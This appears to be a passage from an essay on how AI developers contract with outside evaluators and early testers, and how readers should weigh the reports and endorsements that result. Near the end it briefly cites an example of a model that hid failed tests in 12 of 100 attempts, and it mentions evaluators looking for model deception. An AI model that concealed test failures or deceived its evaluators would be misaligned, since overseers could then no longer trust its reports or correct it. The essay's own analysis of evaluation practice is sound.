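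Less is known about who bears the risk in outside evaluations. OpenAI's contract excerpts don't include a liability clause, so they don't show who would pay for damage to the website attacked in Irregular's hacking test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that legal protection for evaluators could depend on their following agreed methods and staying within the authorised scope. That rule would be hard to apply to Irregular, whose test went beyond the agreed scope by mistake. Evaluators should also settle who pays for stolen credits. METR's account of the $600,000 theft it suffered doesn't mention a bill, but another developer might send one.

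### Is free access a fair exchange?

The best argument that unpaid testing is fair is that testers can refuse. OpenAI said the Sora artists didn't have to give feedback or even use the tool, and they got unlimited use of it when other artists couldn't buy access. An artist who makes a film she wanted to make anyway and then reports a bug has not obviously done unpaid work. Paying everyone who reports a bug would also be expensive, and might attract people who care more about the fee than the product.

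The opposing argument is that developers get more from testers than they give. OpenAI said the artists helped set priorities for features and safeguards, which a company would normally pay staff or consultants to do. OpenAI also offers to pay evaluators, so it accepts that some outside testing deserves compensation. The difference may be that evaluators agree to do a specific piece of work. If so, an artist who tests safeguards on request should be paid too.

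A term can also be unfair even if testers are free to refuse it. Under the Google Workspace agreement, a tester could give Google advice worth $5,000, lose ownership of it and recover at most $100 if the product damaged her property. For artists, much of the value of early access comes from showing new work before anyone else can. If OpenAI did have to approve every output, it controlled that benefit too, and could still promote Sora as a tool that artists had helped shape.

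Free access therefore seems fair compensation when testers choose what to do, can show their results and don't take on large risks. Developers should pay for assigned tasks, regular reports and promotional work. On the public evidence, the Sora artists had a stronger complaint about publicity than about forced labour, because nobody has shown that OpenAI required a minimum amount of work. OpenAI's competition would have been easier to defend if the company had paid every artist whose film it screened and let the others post theirs without its approval.

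## Judging a report or endorsement made under these terms

A developer announcing a new model might link to an outside safety evaluation and an early review, and quote a customer who says the model halved her team's paperwork. All three writers may have used the model free of charge, under terms that gave the developer some control over what they published. Six questions help a reader decide how much weight to give them:

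1. Who could have blocked it? A developer has no reason to block praise, so criticism that it could have blocked is better evidence that it used this power fairly.
2. What did the developer remove? The writer should describe roughly what is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.
3. Who paid? Free use of the model counts as payment.
4. Could the writer have stayed silent? A reviewer who disliked the model may simply not have reviewed it.
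5. Is the released model the one the writer tested?
6. Does the writer disclose the terms?

Readers often can't answer these questions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that developers' system cards sometimes don't name the outside evaluators they mention. Google DeepMind, for example, often referred to outside assessments without naming the assessors, so readers don't know whom to ask about the contract. Because such gaps are common, they are only weak evidence of bad terms. A reader should give less weight to a report that leaves these questions unanswered, but shouldn't assume that the developer censored it.

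An organisation named in a report may also have done less than a reader would assume. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes an international test of AI agents in 2025. Researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, and Kenyan staff co-authored the report on the test. But Adan and colleagues found no record that the institute ran any of the models.

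### How withheld reports mislead

Suppose ten evaluators test a model before its release. Seven reach favourable conclusions and three unfavourable ones. The developer refuses to approve two of the unfavourable reports.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Share unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten evaluations | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| The eight published reports | 7 | 1 | 12.5% |

All eight published reports could be accurate and honest. A reader would go wrong only by assuming that there were no others.

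If the developer disclosed that it had arranged ten evaluations, the reader could work out that between one and three were unfavourable. The missing reports might have an innocent explanation, such as an evaluator running out of time, but the reader would at least know to ask about them.

Reports and endorsements can be selective even when the agreement includes no approval right. A developer might let 40 companies try a model and quote the four that liked it most. An evaluator might run five tests and report only the three with interesting results.

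An evaluator can guard against selective reporting by recording its plan before it starts. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, includes this step, along with documenting and justifying any later changes. The plan for testing an unreleased model might be confidential, but the evaluator could leave a dated copy with someone independent and publish it with the results. This wouldn't help if the developer blocked the whole report, so readers would still need to know how many evaluations had started.

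### Whether the tested model is the released one

Even an evaluator may not know exactly which model it tested. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models during an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results. Some have also switched to weaker versions without notice when their systems were overloaded, and evaluators have little ability to detect this.

Safeguards also affect what a result means. SecureBio requests versions without safety filters to measure what a model could do if someone got around them. The public version might refuse to give advice on growing a virus even if the unfiltered version gives good advice, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

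A reader should also check how long the evaluator had access to the model, because finding no sign of deception is weaker evidence after four days than after four weeks. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas some evaluations last more than 20 business days.

Results can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state which model version and safety settings their conclusions depend on, and that those conclusions no longer be treated as valid after an important change. There is no agreement yet on how large that change would have to be. Until there is, a reader should treat a launch-day review as describing the product as it was at launch.

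### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

A contract can also delay disclosure of who paid. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems created by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. Under their agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly.

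Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. Epoch doesn't explain the delay. The public therefore learned about the arrangement in stages:

| Stage | What Epoch disclosed |
|---|---|
| Launch of the benchmark | Nothing about OpenAI's involvement |
| Around the announcement of o3 | Its partnership with OpenAI |
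| Epoch's later clarification | OpenAI's ownership of the problems and its access to most of the solutions |

The last disclosure mattered most for interpreting o3's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI advertised 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. A reader who knew only that OpenAI had helped pay for the test wouldn't have known that it also had the answers.

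Epoch didn't accuse OpenAI of misusing them. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet. Epoch was still developing a holdout set, problems kept back for checking, and had to test o3 on it first.

The contract doesn't explain everything that went wrong. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that Epoch hadn't disclosed the funding to the contractors who wrote problems, even when OpenAI announced o3. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to the benchmark. Epoch acknowledged that many contributors were unaware of the details, and that its agreement had never stopped it from telling them that an AI company sponsored the work. It said its communication should have been more systematic and transparent.

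Epoch AI defended the partnership itself, saying that good benchmarks are expensive and that it had approached several potential funders before OpenAI provided money and technical expertise. The agreement lets Epoch test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. But Epoch can't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so other evaluators can't easily check its work.

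Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public without being asked. It also planned a 50-problem holdout set for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This check is useful but weaker than one using problems OpenAI never sees, because the company could solve the questions itself.

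Another evaluator could avoid the same delay by signing only if the contract lets it name its funder from the start. If it asks only when the announcement is ready, it must either postpone the announcement or leave the funder out.

### What proposed standards ask for

Several groups have proposed practices for outside evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI developers' industry body, published a report in August 2025 on how its members use third-party assessments. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1. Kalkar and colleagues date its first version to 4 December 2025. Transluce's invitation to the network's launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR and SecureBio.

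Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, propose an audit system that borrows from financial auditing. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is part of a series by an international network of government AI institutes.

| Proposal | Who decides what the public sees | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
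| Frontier Model Forum | Left open | Methods, results and limitations |
| AEF-1 | The evaluator controls how it presents its results | Its methods, conflicts of interest, and limits on access and publication |
| Brundage and colleagues | The auditor decides its conclusions, and an arbitrator settles disputes over redactions | Scope, exclusions, reasoning and degree of confidence |
| ISED | The evaluator decides what to withhold | Purpose, methods, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest |

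The Frontier Model Forum describes its report as an account of current and emerging practice, not a set of prescribed standards. The Forum wants assessors to exercise independent judgment, but also to receive only the minimum information necessary and to follow confidentiality agreements. The report gives assessors no right to publish and leaves rules for sharing findings to future work. A contract that let a developer block any critical report would not clearly conflict with the Forum's report.

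AEF-1 is more demanding. According to Adan and colleagues, it requires at least open-ended access to query the model, enough time and computing power, and autonomy over the scope, methods and presentation of the results. It also bars payment that depends on the findings. AEF-1's implications for approval rights are less clear. Two of its authors, Charles Foster and Michael Chen, worked at METR, which six months later accepted OpenAI's right to approve METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report.

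METR disclosed that right, and Brundage and colleagues include "publication constraints" among the things AEF-1 covers. An evaluator might therefore satisfy the disclosure requirement even if the developer could have blocked its report. But an approval right is harder to reconcile with the evaluator's autonomy over how it presents the results.

SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, takes a firmer position. It shows developers its reports in advance so they can identify confidential business information for redaction, but says they have "no authority" to redact results to conceal a model's performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before release and has published its own report on GPT-5.5.

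This seems to conflict with OpenAI's approval right. SecureBio may have negotiated different terms, or it may have signed the usual ones and never had a report refused. Neither party has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which.

All sides accept that a developer may protect trade secrets, and OpenAI, SecureBio, and Brundage and colleagues all let the developer see a draft. They differ on who settles a disagreement between the developer and an evaluator over whether something is secret. In the earlier example, an unreleased model hid failed tests in 12 of 100 attempts. OpenAI's supplier wording makes that figure confidential, but under SecureBio's policy the developer couldn't remove it just because it looked bad. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer respond, then send any remaining dispute over a redaction to arbitration.

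Arbitration seems the fairest of these, because a developer may exaggerate how much is secret and an evaluator may underestimate it. But the arbitrator would need access to the disputed information and would have to decide within days for the decision to be useful before a launch. Until such arbitrators exist, an evaluator can at least insist on the right to say what kind of information the developer removed, as METR did in its study of Anthropic.

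ISED gives evaluators three main reasons to withhold details: the test data could be dangerous, an attack method could help criminals, or published test questions could end up in a model's training data. It doesn't mention a developer's trade secrets or reputation. It also suggests giving governments and other trusted bodies more detail than the public. Brundage and colleagues similarly want a company's board, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full report. In the invented example, a regulator that received all ten reports would know about the two that the public never saw.

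Industry and government advice also differ on conflicts of interest. ISED includes them in its minimum disclosures, but OpenAI's playbook doesn't ask evaluators to disclose payment or other ties to the developer.

Charnock and colleagues write about access rather than publication, but their three levels of access could make reports easier to compare. At level one, evaluators can only query the model and receive minimal information. At level two, they also get a partial view of the model's internal workings and substantial information, and at level three they get full access to both. A reader who saw "level one" on a report would know that the evaluator couldn't examine the model's internal workings.

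An evaluation could meet all of these standards and still come from an evaluator that is afraid of losing access. Adan and colleagues therefore ask whether an evaluator can keep testing a company's models after criticising them. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the necessary resources were at most partially independent. That result partly follows from their definition, which counts being able to keep testing as part of independence. But it is still useful to ask whether any evaluator that depends on a developer for early access could keep testing its models after criticising them.

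### What to put in a disclosure statement

A useful disclosure statement can fit in a paragraph. It should cover:

- the writer's relationship with the developer, which METR shows on its website by marking each evaluation "Partnership" or "No company involvement";
- the version tested, the dates, the settings and safeguards, and any known differences from the released model;
- payment, free model use and other ties, or a statement that there were none;
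- whether the developer could comment on the text, remove parts of it or block it;
- what the developer removed and whether that affects the conclusions;
- any tests that the writer planned or ran but didn't report;
- whether the writer could have chosen not to publish.

The contract has to allow this, which OpenAI's supplier wording might not, so an evaluator should agree on the statement before signing.

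The most important facts should also appear wherever other people repeat the result. Our World in Data, for example, tells readers of its FrontierMath data that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that the scores include OpenAI's own models, so someone who sees only the chart can still learn about the conflict of interest.

An evaluator's statement might read as follows (the details are invented):

> We tested a version of Model X from 5 to 16 October, without its usual safeguards. The developer has since released a later version, which we have not tested. The developer gave us $40,000 of free model use and no other payment. Under our contract, it could read our draft and remove trade secrets, but we decided whether to publish. It removed two paragraphs about training methods, neither of which affects our conclusions. We report all five tests we planned.

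A customer's quotation needs only a sentence or two of disclosure, such as "We used the model free for six weeks before its release. The developer asked us for this quotation and approved the wording."
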